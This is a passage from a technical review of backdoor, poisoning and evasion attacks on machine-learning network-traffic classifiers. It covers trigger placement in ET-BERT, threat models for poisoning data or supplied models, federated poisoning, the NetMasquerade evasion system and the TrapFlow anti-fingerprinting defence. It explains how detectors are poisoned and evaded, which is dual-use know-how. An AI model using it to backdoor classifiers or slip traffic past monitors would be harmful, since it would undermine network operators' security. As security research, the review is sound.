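| Learned bytes at the start | 25.7% | 13.7% | 20.3% |

Position clearly mattered more than the choice of bytes. Random bytes at the start caused most of the drop in accuracy, and replacing them with learned bytes lowered accuracy by only another 1 to 8 percentage points. Random bytes at the end had almost no effect, probably because the model rarely received them. ET-BERT reads 128 bytes per packet, according to Seok and Sohn's *Adversarial Attacks on Pre-trained Deep Learning Models for Encrypted Traffic Analysis*, while the packets in these datasets averaged between 919 and 1,106 bytes. A trigger spread evenly over 1,500 bytes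 might suit the network in *TrojanFlow*, but it would mostly fall outside the bytes ET-BERT reads.

Much of AdvTraffic's effect comes from changing the headers. When Jing and colleagues only inserted bytes before the payload, accuracy was 34 percentage points higher on the VPN data, 86 on Tor and 80 on TLS 1.3 than when they also changed the headers. Accuracy on Tor and TLS 1.3 was above 95%, close to the accuracy on unaltered packets. The inserted bytes alone lowered accuracy substantially only on the VPN data.

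The likely reason is that ET-BERT was recognising individual connections by their sequence numbers, a shortcut that AdvTraffic removes. The TLS 1.3 data contained 178,681 packets from only 847 flows, or about 211 packets per flow. ET-BERT's accuracy on unaltered TLS 1.3 traffic was also far lower, at 60.5%, when it labelled flows instead of single packets. An operator who tested the model on new connections might find it less accurate on unaltered traffic, but also less sensitive to changes in these header fields.

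Seok and Sohn's attack on ET-BERT finds the tokens that most affect the label and replaces them with others from the model's vocabulary. ET-BERT's tokens overlap, so the bytes $a, b, c$ become the tokens $ab$ and $bc$, and a change to $b$ alters both. The attack therefore adjusts neighbouring tokens to match. On 100 samples from each of four datasets, it changed the label in 96% to 100% of cases by altering 3.4% to 8.1% of the tokens. The smallest share, 3.4%, was for TLS 1.3 traffic and corresponds to roughly one byte in a sample of 64 tokens.

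The paper shows one altered sample for each of its four datasets. In three of the samples, changing a single byte changed the label. Judging by the layout of the TCP header, that byte was in the window size in one VPN sample, the timestamp in the other, and the destination port in the TLS 1.3 sample, even though preprocessing was supposed to remove the ports. These are only examples, but they suggest that an attacker can change the label ET-BERT assigns without altering the encrypted data.

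The two attacks differ in whether the receiver can use the altered packet. Seok and Sohn overwrite bytes and regard the result as a transmission error. The altered packet delivers no usable data, and the receiving computer can request the data again or discard them. AdvTraffic stores the original header values at the end of the packet, and software at the receiving end restores the packet before the application reads it. The ciphertext is intact at that point, so decryption works normally. The 32 bytes increase the average packet size by 2.9% to 3.4%, and modifying a packet takes about 0.45 milliseconds. Firewalls along the route that track TCP connections might still reject packets with unexpected sequence numbers.

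A backdoor could use the same positions, but its task is harder because it must produce the target class, while AdvTraffic counts any wrong label as a success. On the VPN data, which has 12 classes, AdvTraffic caused errors on about 74% of packets. If those errors were spread evenly over the 11 wrong classes, only about 7% of packets would receive any particular wrong label. Unless the errors happened to cluster in the target class, backdoor training would have to make the classifier assign that class to the other packets.

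The effect also depends on the classifier. Jing and colleagues applied the changes developed for ET-BERT to a one-dimensional convolutional network that reads bytes. Its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.2% on the VPN data and from 77.5% to 63.1% on TLS 1.3 applications, which were much smaller drops than ET-BERT's. The network in *TrojanFlow* is of this general type, so ET-BERT's sensitivity to the first few bytes does not explain the success of the learned payload trigger.

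A trigger that the sending program writes into its own Client Hello would need no restoration. Its usefulness depends on whether the classifier labels packets or sessions. A connection normally has only one Client Hello, so a model that labels each packet separately would receive the trigger once and classify all later packets as usual. Many of the classifiers that Wickramasinghe and colleagues reviewed take the first 784 bytes of a session as input. The opening TCP exchange takes up about 162 of those bytes and a typical Client Hello about 600, so the input would usually include the trigger, which could determine the label for the whole session.

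## How a backdoor gets into a traffic classifier

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence training, and published attacks rely on very different ways of doing this. A threat model specifies what the attacker is assumed to know, what they can change and what the victim still controls. The strongest attackers train the classifier themselves and hand it over. Weaker ones supply a dataset, or only send some of the traffic that the victim will record and train on. Weaker access is easier to get, but it limits the choice of trigger and often prevents the attacker from changing labels.

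### Supplying the trained model

*TrojanFlow* requires an attacker who controls the entire training process, because the trigger generator and the classifier are trained together. Severi and colleagues believe that this threat model is "rapidly becoming obsolete", at least in cybersecurity. They think security companies increasingly distrust outside model providers and paid training services, and will probably also start checking the code and machines they use for training. They base this on a general trend towards stricter practice and give no figures on where operators get their models.

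Research practice suggests the opposite. *Website fingerprinting* means working out which sites someone visits from their encrypted traffic. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) notes that many researchers in this field hand training over to cloud servers or adapt pre-trained models. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) compares four pre-trained traffic models, including ET-BERT, YaTC and netFound, and uses a saved copy of netFound's trained weights. This is only modest evidence, because researchers may accept risks that a security company would not.

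The closest demonstration of an attack on a shared model comes from radio fingerprinting, which identifies a wireless device by tiny manufacturing flaws that affect its signal. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes downloading pre-trained models from public sites as common practice. Their attacker downloads a clean model, adds a backdoor and republishes it as an improved version. The attacker never sees the victim's data or labels and takes no part in the victim's training.

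A pre-trained model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the victim trains a small classifier $g$ to turn representations into labels. The attacker can't choose a target class without knowing the victim's classes, so they choose representations instead. They prepare several triggers $t_j$, pair each with its own representation $r_j$, and retrain the model into a backdoored version $f_b$ that satisfies

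$$f_b(x) \approx f(x), \qquad f_b(x + t_j) \approx r_j$$

The first condition keeps the victim's classifier accurate on clean inputs. The second gives all inputs with trigger $t_j$ nearly the same representation, so the classifier will tend to give them the same label, whatever that turns out to be. An attacker who uses several triggers with different representations is more likely to reach several labels. The retraining needs only a small amount of unlabelled data, which can come from a different source than the victim's. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack worked on Wi-Fi signals and on LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system.

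Their triggers are short bursts of random noise, and half of them are copies of the others with the sign of every value reversed. This doesn't work with packet lengths, because an attacker can usually only increase them. An attack on a pre-trained traffic model would need another way to keep its triggers distinct.

When Lin and colleagues published ET-BERT in 2022, they warned that an attacker could add rare tokens to the pre-training data to produce a model that still favours the attacker's class after a user fine-tunes it on clean examples. They added that nobody had yet studied how to build such tokens for encrypted traffic. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Telecommunications* (2024), a survey, still listed this as a question for future research, and no demonstration on a pre-trained traffic model seems to have followed.

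The idea of using rare tokens as triggers comes from language models and fits traffic poorly. Some word fragments almost never occur in ordinary text, but ET-BERT's tokens are byte pairs, and all 65,536 pairs are about equally common in ciphertext. If the model reads 128 bytes of ciphertext (127 overlapping pairs), any given pair will appear by chance in about one packet in 500. The attacker would need several chosen tokens together, or a token that is rare in a cleartext field. The lack of a demonstration may therefore reflect some technical difficulty as well as a lack of interest.

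An attacker can also compromise the software that runs the training. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed that, with a malicious add-on, a single poisoned sample could be enough to implant a backdoor in an image classifier.

### Supplying the dataset

An attacker who cannot supply the model may still be able to supply its training data. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, describe an attacker who adds a trigger to malicious traffic, relabels it as harmless, and uploads the result to a research data-sharing site such as Zenodo or Kaggle. The attacker could also set up a copy of the site that hosts the original dataset, or bribe or infiltrate a data-labeling company. The victim trains the model on their own machines and finds nothing wrong with its accuracy.

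Høyheim and colleagues, at a Norwegian defence research institute, point out that military users may have to rely on open data because good labelled examples of attacks are scarce. Civilian researchers also depend on a few public datasets, so a tampered copy of a popular one could affect many models.

Very few altered training samples may be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset with more than 80 statistics per flow and a neural network with five hidden layers. In a test with brute-force attacks, which try one password after another, they poisoned 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in every million. The attack success rate was 28%, and it rose to 79% with 0.002% poisoned and to 100% with 0.005%.

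Triggers in timing statistics, such as the total time between packets in one direction, worked at very low poisoning rates, while triggers in the number of packets per second needed more poisoned data. Combining two statistics made the attack stronger. Triggers in two packet-rate statistics that were weak separately came close to 100% success when combined, even at the lowest poisoning rates tested. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97% in the tests that combined a flow's duration with its forward timing.

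Spelter and colleagues wrote the trigger values into the flow statistics and did not build packets to match, and some of the altered flows may be impossible. Suppose a flow lasts $D$ seconds, and the gaps between the packets in one direction add up to $T$. The gaps all fall within the flow, so

$$T \le D$$

A trigger that raises $T$ to 12 seconds in a 10-second flow would describe traffic that nobody could send. Such a flow is also unlike anything in the clean data, which could make the backdoor easier to learn. A rate of 0.001% may therefore be too optimistic for an attacker who has to send real packets.

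### Poisoning without changing labels

Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one or a few computers on the monitored network and can make extra connections from them. The victim records this traffic and labels it correctly, so the attack is clean-label poisoning. The attacker also has a small sample of labelled traffic similar to the victim's, but no access to the model's internals.

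The classifiers in the main experiments take summaries of connection logs as input. Each summary covers 30 seconds of traffic for one computer and one destination port.

The attack begins by finding the statistics that best separate malicious from harmless traffic. One method, SHAP, estimates how much each statistic contributes to a model's answers, but it requires many queries to the victim's classifier. The attacker can avoid these queries by training a decision tree on their own data and ranking the statistics by information gain. If a question about one statistic divides $n$ summaries into groups $b$ of size $n_b$, the gain is

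$$\text{gain} = H(Y) - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, H(Y \mid b), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $Y$ is the label and $p_c$ is the share of summaries in class $c$. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid b)$ is the uncertainty left within group $b$. If 50 of 100 summaries are malicious, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose 40 summaries contain more than 20 connections, and 36 of those are malicious, compared with 14 of the other 60. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.66 bits, so the number of connections gives a gain of 0.34 bits.

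Next, the attacker chooses a value for each of the eight most useful statistics. Extra connections can raise a count or a total but cannot lower it, so the attacker picks a high value, the 95th percentile of the malicious summaries in their data. The trigger is a run of real connections from their own malicious traffic that comes close to these values. A computer under the attacker's control makes the same connections during harmless activity while the victim is collecting training data. Later, malware makes them again to pass as harmless.

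The attacker puts a pattern typical of malware into traffic that the victim will label as harmless. This works if the victim labels traffic by which computers are known to be infected. If the victim uses an existing detection tool instead, the tool might flag the trigger connections, and the poisoned samples would not get the harmless label the attacker needs.

### How well clean-label poisoning works

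The main tests used recordings of traffic from Neris, a network of hijacked computers, mixed with ordinary traffic from a university. The attack on gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, succeeded up to 70% of the time with 0.1% of the training summaries poisoned and up to 95% with 1% poisoned. Choosing the statistics by information gain worked best on average on this dataset, and SHAP did no better than the methods that need no queries. Using eight randomly chosen statistics sometimes worked but generally gave worse results. F1 on clean data fell by less than 0.04 on average across these tests.

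The poisoning rate can be translated into time. Suppose the victim trains on a million summaries, and the attacker's computer produces one poisoned summary every 30 seconds. Poisoning 0.1% of the data then takes

$$1{,}000 \times 30 \text{ s} = 30{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 8.3 \text{ hours}$$

and poisoning 1% takes about three and a half days. A single computer could manage either, provided that the victim was recording at the time and kept those recordings for training.

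The attack worked less well on a feed-forward neural network. The basic trigger succeeded about 70% of the time. A shortened version, which left out connections not needed to produce the chosen values, succeeded about 40% of the time. A third version, which used a statistical model of ordinary traffic to fill in the details that the trigger did not depend on, succeeded more than 70% of the time with fewer connections than the other two. On boosted trees, all three versions succeeded more than 80% of the time when at least 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

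Trees may be more vulnerable because they test whether a total is above or below a threshold. If the trigger contains 40 connections, every summary that includes it has at least 40, whether the other traffic adds 5 or 30. A tree can capture this pattern with one threshold. Severi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The attack was much weaker when an autoencoder produced the features. The autoencoder compressed each block of 100 consecutive connections into a shorter list of numbers, which a feed-forward network then classified. The trigger was 50 connections long, or half a block, because smaller triggers had worked poorly.

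| Training data poisoned | Attack success rate with autoencoder features |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 6.6% |
| 2% | 16.6% |
| 5% | 40.6% |
| 10% | 63.4% |

Severi and colleagues expected a weaker result because an autoencoder learns to rebuild its input without using labels, and a detail that matters to the attacker may be lost in the compression. The 6.6% is not directly comparable with the 95% for boosted trees, since the classifier, the unit of traffic and the trigger all differ. The feed-forward network with ordinary statistics is a closer comparison, and the attack usually succeeded there. With the autoencoder at 0.5% poisoning, a trigger that filled half the block fooled the classifier only 1.3% of the time, so the extra connections did little without the backdoor.

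There is no such reassurance for the other models. Severi and colleagues measured success on samples that an untampered model had classified correctly before they added the trigger. This excludes samples that the model would have misclassified anyway, but not samples that the extra connections alone would have made it misclassify.

The attack also worked on another botnet and on application classification, where the goal was to pass off video as chat or file transfer. An employee could use such a backdoor to hide a banned application. The application tests used the non-VPN part of the ISCX collection, which was so small that 0.1% of the training data in the chat test was a single sample.

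An attacker on a real network would face further difficulties. The trigger may span two 30-second windows, which splits its statistics between two summaries. The statistical model can also produce combinations of values that no real TCP connection would have. Severi and colleagues suggest checking the model's output against a formal description of TCP and discarding whatever fails.

Websites can similarly poison their own visitors' traffic to mislead eavesdroppers. *TrapFlow* (2024) does this with backdoor learning.

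### Recordings from a single device

Chathoth and Lee's burst trigger also leaves the labels correct. It enters the training set through packet recordings of harmless traffic, which a victim might collect from third parties or public sources.

In most tests, the altered recordings came from only one device, yet the trigger also worked on malicious traffic from the other devices. The classifier had evidently linked harmless traffic to the burst itself, not just to the habits of one device.

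Chathoth and Lee say the attack needs 1% or less of the training data, but their main results use 2% and their other tests range from 0.5% to 10%. At 2%, the trigger worked 82% of the time for a flood of connection requests and 92% of the time for an attack that sends malformed data to find software faults. Classifiers that had to name the type of attack were about as vulnerable as those that only separated malicious from harmless traffic, with success rates of 84% and 87% on the two datasets.

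These poisoning rates count every sample from the altered recordings. The attacker inserted bursts at only a fifth of the packets, so some of those samples may contain little or no trace of the trigger. A burst can also affect the samples that follow it, because the classifier's statistics depend on earlier traffic. Even so, the share of samples from which the classifier learned the trigger could be well below 2%.

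Several neural network designs, including a convolutional one, proved vulnerable in a test with 10% of the data poisoned. All of them kept at least 99% accuracy on clean traffic.

### Federated training

In federated learning, several organisations or devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. This suits network traffic because recordings can reveal a network's weak points. A central server sends the current model to some of the clients, each client trains it on local data, and the server combines the results, typically by averaging them:

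$$\phi_{t+1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $k$ is the number of clients in the round, and $\phi_{t+1}$ is the new shared model. A malicious client fully controls its own data, labels and training, but it contributes only one of the $k$ models. It also receives the shared model in every round, so it can test possible triggers directly.

Nazzal and colleagues used this access to search for triggers with their genetic algorithm. Each malicious client then poisons up to half of its data. A model returned by such a client might look unusual to the server, so the attack also tries to keep it close to what honest clients would send. The client minimises

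$$L(D_m; \phi) + \rho\, \lVert \Delta_m - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}} \rVert_2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the client's data $D_m$. The second penalises the distance between the client's update $\Delta_m$ and the average honest update, and $\rho$ sets the weight of this penalty. The attacker cannot see the honest updates, so it has to estimate them from the shared model.

The attack succeeded about 98% to 100% of the time, but the number of malicious clients is unclear. Nazzal and colleagues say that 10% of clients were malicious, while the captions of their result charts give 20% and 50%. With ten clients per round and equal amounts of data, one malicious client could poison at most 5% of a round's data, two could poison 10%, and five could poison 25%. The discrepancy matters because an attack that requires compromising half of the clients is much less worrying than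 one that requires a single client.

The experiment also gave every client a random share of the same data. In practice, a hospital and a factory would have very different traffic, which could make a malicious update harder to spot or the combined model less stable. Each malicious client had its own trigger, so Nazzal and colleagues measured success separately for each one. They did not test a coordinated attack in which all the malicious clients teach the model the same trigger.

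A later study of federated intrusion detection suggests that trigger size matters. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) found that strong triggers succeeded about 95% of the time, while a weak one succeeded 40% of the time on an undefended model.

The five attacks below differ in what they poison as well as in how much access they need:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | What the researchers altered |
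|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojanFlow* | All data, labels and training | 20% of samples outside the target class | 99.6% to 99.8% | Packet lengths |
| Spelter and colleagues | Part of the training data | 0.001% to 0.005% | 28% to 100% | Flow statistics |
| Severi and colleagues, boosted trees | Connections from their own computers | 0.1% to 1% | Up to 70% to 95% | Connection logs |
| Chathoth and Lee | Recordings of harmless traffic | 2% | 39% to 98% | Recorded packets |
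| Nazzal and colleagues | Data, labels and training at some clients | Up to half of each malicious client's data | 98% to 100% | Flow statistics |

Attackers with more access did not poison a smaller share of the training data. The lowest rate comes from an attack that edited flow statistics directly, and TrojanFlow's attacker, who controls everything, has no reason to keep the rate low. The two attacks built from connections or packets better indicate what an outsider could do, and both needed to poison between 0.1% and 2% of the training data.

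### The alternative of evading an untampered model

All of these routes require the attacker to act before or during training. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative that does not change the model. Their system, NetMasquerade, learns to get malicious traffic past a detector using only whether each attempt got through. The attacker does not need to know the model, its features or its training data.

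NetMasquerade has two parts. Traffic-BERT is a Transformer that learns what ordinary traffic looks like by filling in missing packet sizes and delays, using more than a million flows from a public recording of internet traffic. A second, smaller network learns by trial and error where to change a delay or insert a packet in a malicious flow, and Traffic-BERT supplies a realistic value for that position. The reward for each attempt is

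$$r = r_E + \beta\, r_D + \gamma\, r_M$$

where $r_E$ rewards getting past the detector, $r_D$ penalises each change, and $r_M$ penalises changes that would spoil the attack, such as slowing down a flood of requests. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the two penalties. The system makes at most ten changes to a flow.

The researchers replayed 12 kinds of malicious traffic against six detectors. The success rate averaged nearly 97% overall and between 92% and 99% for individual detectors. Preparing Traffic-BERT took about 75 hours, but the attacker can do this in advance without contacting the target. The second stage usually took about an hour and used between 1,000 and 2,000 test flows. Against one detector, 500 test flows were enough to reach 70% of the final success rate. A busy data-centre server handles some 500 flows per second, so 2,000 test flows equal about four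 seconds of its traffic.

These results weaken the argument, which Severi and colleagues also make in their conference slides, that evasion takes a lot of effort because every sample needs a new alteration. NetMasquerade does compute a new alteration for each flow, but after its hour of training it needs no more feedback and can produce about 4,200 altered packets per second, so the effort per flow is no longer much of an obstacle.

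In the same experiments, the researchers also tried a cruder method for comparison, combining random changes to delays with randomly inserted or repeated packets. It got past the six untampered detectors 39% to 53% of the time on average. One of those detectors was Kitsune, whose 115 statistics Chathoth and Lee used for their own classifiers. The random changes hid 81% of Mirai traffic from Kitsune, while the burst trigger hid 39% of it from a backdoored classifier. These figures strengthen the suspicion that a burst of extra packets could hide some malicious traffic without any backdoor. They do not show that the backdoor was useless, because the detectors and the changes were different.

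Backdoors keep an advantage in some situations. NetMasquerade depends on a detector that sits in the traffic's path and blocks what it classifies as malicious, because a monitor that only raises alerts gives an outside attacker no feedback to learn from. This feedback also does not reveal which class a model assigned, so it would be of little help to someone who wants a classifier to label file sharing specifically as a video call. The six detectors use patterns such as packet sizes and delays and ignore the payload, so the results do not apply to payload-based classifiers.

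For an outsider who only wants to get malicious traffic past a blocking detector, evasion currently looks easier than planting a backdoor. Retraining on clean data may remove the backdoor, and the attacker would then have to wait for another chance to poison the data. After a similar update, an evasion attacker could practise again for an hour. The evasion attacker also learns at once whether an attempt has worked, while someone who poisons data may not know whether the victim used it until they try the trigger on the finished model.

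### Real-world cases

None of these studies reports a backdoor in a traffic classifier outside a laboratory, and the wider research on traffic backdoors doesn't appear to document one either. The nearest precedents are attacks on ordinary software. Rahaman and colleagues mention the compromises of XZ Utils (a compression tool) and LiteLLM (a package for working with language models), which both put malicious code into software that many developers install.

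The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because an operator who discovered a missed attack would probably treat it as an ordinary detection error.

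## Backdoors used to protect browsing privacy

In website fingerprinting, the observer who trains the classifier is spying on users, so a backdoor in the classifier can protect those users. The observer has to collect training traffic from the websites, so a website can poison the training data just by changing how it sends packets.

### Website fingerprinting

Tor passes a user's traffic through three relays, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the site they are visiting. Someone who watches the link to the first relay, such as an internet provider, knows the user's address but sees only encrypted cells of about 512 bytes. The cells are all the same size, so only their direction and timing can reveal which page the user is visiting.

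The observer visits a list of sites many times through Tor and records each visit as a trace, a sequence of packet times and directions. The observer labels each trace with the site's name, trains a classifier on the labelled traces, and then uses it on other people's traffic. In a closed-world test, users visit only sites on the list. An open-world test adds visits to other sites, which the classifier should reject.

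Two especially relevant classifiers, Deep Fingerprinting (DF) and Robust Fingerprinting (RF), are convolutional networks. DF takes only packet directions as input, while RF takes counts of the packets travelling each way in short time slots.

Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, tested DF and RF against background traffic from real Tor users, recorded at a relay they ran. When trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, DF correctly identified 92.2% of the visits to listed pages. If there were ten other visits for every visit to a listed page, 95.6% of its identifications would be right. RF failed almost completely in this test because it depends on timing, but it did as well as DF when the training and test data each included visits from both countries.

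### Two padding defences

Most defences add dummy packets, delay real ones, or do both. FRONT adds dummy packets near the start of a page load, where, according to *State Machine Frameworks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2023), a trace contains most of the features that classifiers use. The number of dummy packets is random, and so are their times, which follow a Rayleigh distribution. *WFDefProxy* (2021) gives its density as

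$$R(t; w) = \frac{t}{w^2}\, e^{-t^2/2w^2}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the start of the visit, and FRONT picks a new $w$ between 1 and 13 seconds for each visit. The density peaks at $t = w$, so if $w$ is 3, dummy packets are most frequent three seconds into the visit.

FRONT never delays real packets, so they stay in their original order. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Order Matters*, trained a small network on the packet directions of FRONT-protected visits to 95 sites. It identified the site in 54.2% of visits, compared with 94.1% for a network trained and tested on unprotected traffic. When they shuffled the packets within each trace and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 7.6%. The packet order had evidently revealed much of the information FRONT was meant to hide.

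Palette sorts pages into groups and makes all the pages in a group load in the same pattern, so that ideally an observer can identify only the group. This adds traffic and makes pages load more slowly. *Lightening the Load* (2025) points out that related defences, which fit each group of pages into one common sequence, work poorly on websites that were not in the data used to design the defences.

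### How TrapFlow works

In *Red Pill and Blue Pill* (2024), Liang, Gong and colleagues proposed a defence that they later renamed TrapFlow. Its trigger is a series of dummy bursts that the web server sends to the user during a page load. Most of their tests used seven bursts, totalling 20,000 packets in the heavy version (about 2,857 per burst) and 4,000 in the light one (about 571 per burst).

The defender chooses one page as the target class, and that page's server adds the trigger to some visits. The observer's software records these visits and labels them correctly, so this is clean-label poisoning. Later, the servers of other pages add the trigger to protect a visitor, and the observer's classifier should report the target page instead. People who visit the target page itself get little protection, because the trigger leads the classifier to report the page they are visiting.

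Correct labels make the backdoor harder to plant. The classifier can already recognise the target page from its ordinary traffic, so it has little reason to learn the trigger. Liang and colleagues analyse the problem using the features $\phi(x)$ that a classifier extracts from a trace $x$. If the trigger makes a small change $\delta$, then

$$\phi(x + \delta) \approx \phi(x) + J\delta \approx \phi(x)$$

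where $J$ measures how strongly the features respond to changes in the input. A poisoned trace then has nearly the same effect on training as a clean one, and the classifier learns nothing new from it.

They therefore look for the trigger that changes the trace most for a given number of packets $\epsilon$. If burst $i$ has $\delta_i$ packets and starts at position $k_i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the trace with the trigger, the aim is

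$$\max_{k,\,\delta}\ D(\hat{x}, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \delta_i = \epsilon$$

$D$ is related to the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, but is faster to compute. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. For example, turning out-in-out into out-in-in-in-out takes two insertions, so the edit distance is 2.

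The ordinary edit distance cannot help choose where to put the bursts. Inserting 20,000 packets anywhere gives a distance of exactly 20,000, because the two sequences differ in length by that amount. The choice of positions must therefore depend on how the fast version differs from the ordinary one, or on cutting the traces to a fixed length first. $D$ also compares a trace only with its own altered copy, so it measures how much the trigger changes the trace, but not whether the result looks unlike normal traffic to other pages.

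Liang and colleagues optimise the trigger in two ways. The static version makes all bursts equally long and picks the best positions from 20 random candidates. It needs the complete trace in advance, so it is useful only in the laboratory. The dynamic version picks random positions, and an LSTM network reads the trace up to each position and decides how long the burst should be. They trained this network on a separate dataset of 877 sites, using the loss

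$$L = -D(x, \hat{x}) + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \delta_i - \Delta_{\max}\Big)^2$$

The first term rewards large changes, and the second keeps the total close to the budget $\Delta_{\max}$. A server can use this method during a live page load because the method needs only the packets already sent.

The learned burst lengths seem to matter. With completely random triggers and correct labels, six classifiers still identified 42.6% of visits on average, compared with 5.9% for the dynamic trigger. Random triggers with false labels lowered accuracy to 11.4%, but a website cannot change the observer's labels.

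### Results in simulation and on Tor

The main tests used a public dataset of 95 pages with 1,000 traces each, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Liang and colleagues inserted the dummy packets into stored traces and averaged the results over ten randomly chosen target pages.

| Defence | Overhead | Added loading time | RF accuracy | DF accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
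| FRONT | 79.0% | 0% | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| Palette | 122.5% | 9.0% | 31.6% | 12.3% |
| TrapFlow, light | 14.7% | 0% | 16.8% | 11.3% |
| TrapFlow, heavy | 73.7% | 0% | 5.8% | 3.9% |

The TrapFlow rows are for the dynamic trigger. Palette's overhead is 48 percentage points higher than heavy TrapFlow's, though the difference is given as 48% in the paper's summary. In relative terms, Palette sends about 66% more dummy data. Palette did better on a second dataset, where it lowered RF's accuracy to 15.5% with an overhead of 59.4%. Light TrapFlow still did better than Palette there, lowering accuracy to 7.2% with an overhead of 18.6%.

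The bursts may be large enough to confuse a classifier even without a backdoor. Shadbeh and colleagues follow a common convention and cut traces to 5,000 packets. If the classifiers in the TrapFlow tests did the same, a single heavy burst near the start would fill more than half of the input and push out much of the real page. The overhead figure is also puzzling, because if 20,000 packets are an overhead of 73.7%, the average page load must have about 27,000 packets, or 14 megabytes, far more than such a classifier takes as input.

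It is also unclear how much of the training data the defender poisoned. Liang and colleagues chose a poisoning rate of 1%, which they defined as the share of the target label's traces that were altered. Each page had 800 training traces, so 1% would be eight visits. If they meant 1% of the whole training set, it would be 760 visits, or 95% of the visits to the target page. The server would then have to send the trigger almost every time someone loaded that page.

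For the live test, the researchers sent real Tor traffic through a private bridge, an unlisted entry relay they controlled. Automated browsers in another country loaded 100 popular sites at least 100 times each. RF identified 85.6% of visits with no defense, 82.9% with FRONT, 37.5% with Palette and 6.6% with TrapFlow. TrapFlow lengthened loading times by only 1.2%. Its overhead is listed as 103.5% in the results table but 63.4% in the text. The table's figure is more credible, because further tests at different connection speeds gave overheads between 101% and 104%.

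The slowest connection in those tests ran at 80 megabits per second. At that speed, 20,000 cells of 512 bytes take about one second to arrive, but at 10 megabits per second they would take about eight. TrapFlow does not deliberately delay real packets, but its dummy packets could still delay them on a slow connection.

The bridge test also does not account for an observer who recognises and drops dummy packets from a Tor relay when collecting training traces, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge is possible. The observer's own Tor software can decrypt the cells it receives and read their types. A real deployment would therefore have to send the trigger from the web server, as ordinary-looking data. Even then, the browser would need a mechanism for discarding the padding, and an observer who controls the browser might use that mechanism to identify the trigger.

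### What the observer can do about it

Liang and colleagues tested four countermeasures. Tik-Tok, the third classifier in the table, is a version of DF that also uses timing.

| Observer's countermeasure | RF accuracy | DF accuracy | Tik-Tok accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Delete incoming packets at seven random places in each training trace | 8.7% | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Filter out unusual training traces | 2.3% | 2.1% | 5.2% |
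| Train for 50 rounds instead of 30 | 22.1% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tune on a small set of clean traces | 0.3% | 28.5% | 21.3% |

None of the countermeasures tested raised accuracy above 29%, but the results are erratic. Fine-tuning helped DF and Tik-Tok but not RF, while longer training helped only RF. The deletion test is also weak, because the observer removed packets at random. An observer could instead search both training traces and users' traffic for runs of thousands of incoming packets, which should be fairly easy to find.

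An observer could avoid poisoned data by training on traces from before the website began using TrapFlow. Liang and colleagues tested a classifier trained only on clean traces, and its accuracy on triggered visits still fell to 17.1%. If this figure is comparable with the main results, most of TrapFlow's protection comes from disruption by the dummy packets, and the backdoor lowers accuracy by perhaps another 11 percentage points. Filtering out every poisoned trace would not help the observer much, since the resulting classifier would also be trained only on clean traces.

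Traces also become outdated as web pages change. In tests by Shadbeh and colleagues, RF's F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.91 after two months and to 0.75 after six.

*Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* describes a method that aims to remove the poison after training. It estimates how much each training trace contributed to the classifier's errors on visits known to contain the trigger. It then alters those visits, gives them random labels and repeats the estimate. The method treats training traces whose influence changes sharply as poisoned and weakens the parameters that matter most for them. Accuracy on a test set containing triggers was 83.2%, compared with 12.4% for DF. However, the poisoned traces in this experiment had false labels, and the method started with 300 test visits known to contain the trigger. It would probably be less effective against TrapFlow, whose trigger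 also defeats classifiers that have never seen poisoned data.

The observer's best response may be to collect triggered traces from every page and label them correctly. The trigger would then appear with many different labels and would no longer predict the target page. TrapFlow would become an ordinary padding defence, and the classifier could learn to recognise pages despite the extra packets. Tests of padding defences normally let the observer train on correctly labelled defended traces, as Xu and colleagues did with FRONT. RF's accuracy of 96.8% against FRONT would be hard to explain otherwise. Liang and colleagues argue that retraining fails against TrapFlow, but their main experiments do not include this case, so the comparison with FRONT and Palette probably favours TrapFlow.

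Websites would find it hard to keep triggered traces from the observer. Over Tor, the observer's software looks much like any other visitor, so a page that sends the trigger to real users will also send it to the observer. The protected pages could leave the trigger off for months and then switch it on, but this would work only until the observer collected new data. Shadbeh and colleagues found that DF needed just 70 traces per page to identify 90% of visits to listed pages. For 100 pages, at no more than 45 seconds per visit, one browser could collect that many in

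$$100 \times 70 \times 45 \text{ s} = 315{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 3.6 \text{ days}$$

Padding might make the pages harder to learn, so the observer could need more traces than this.

### Why the trigger is so large

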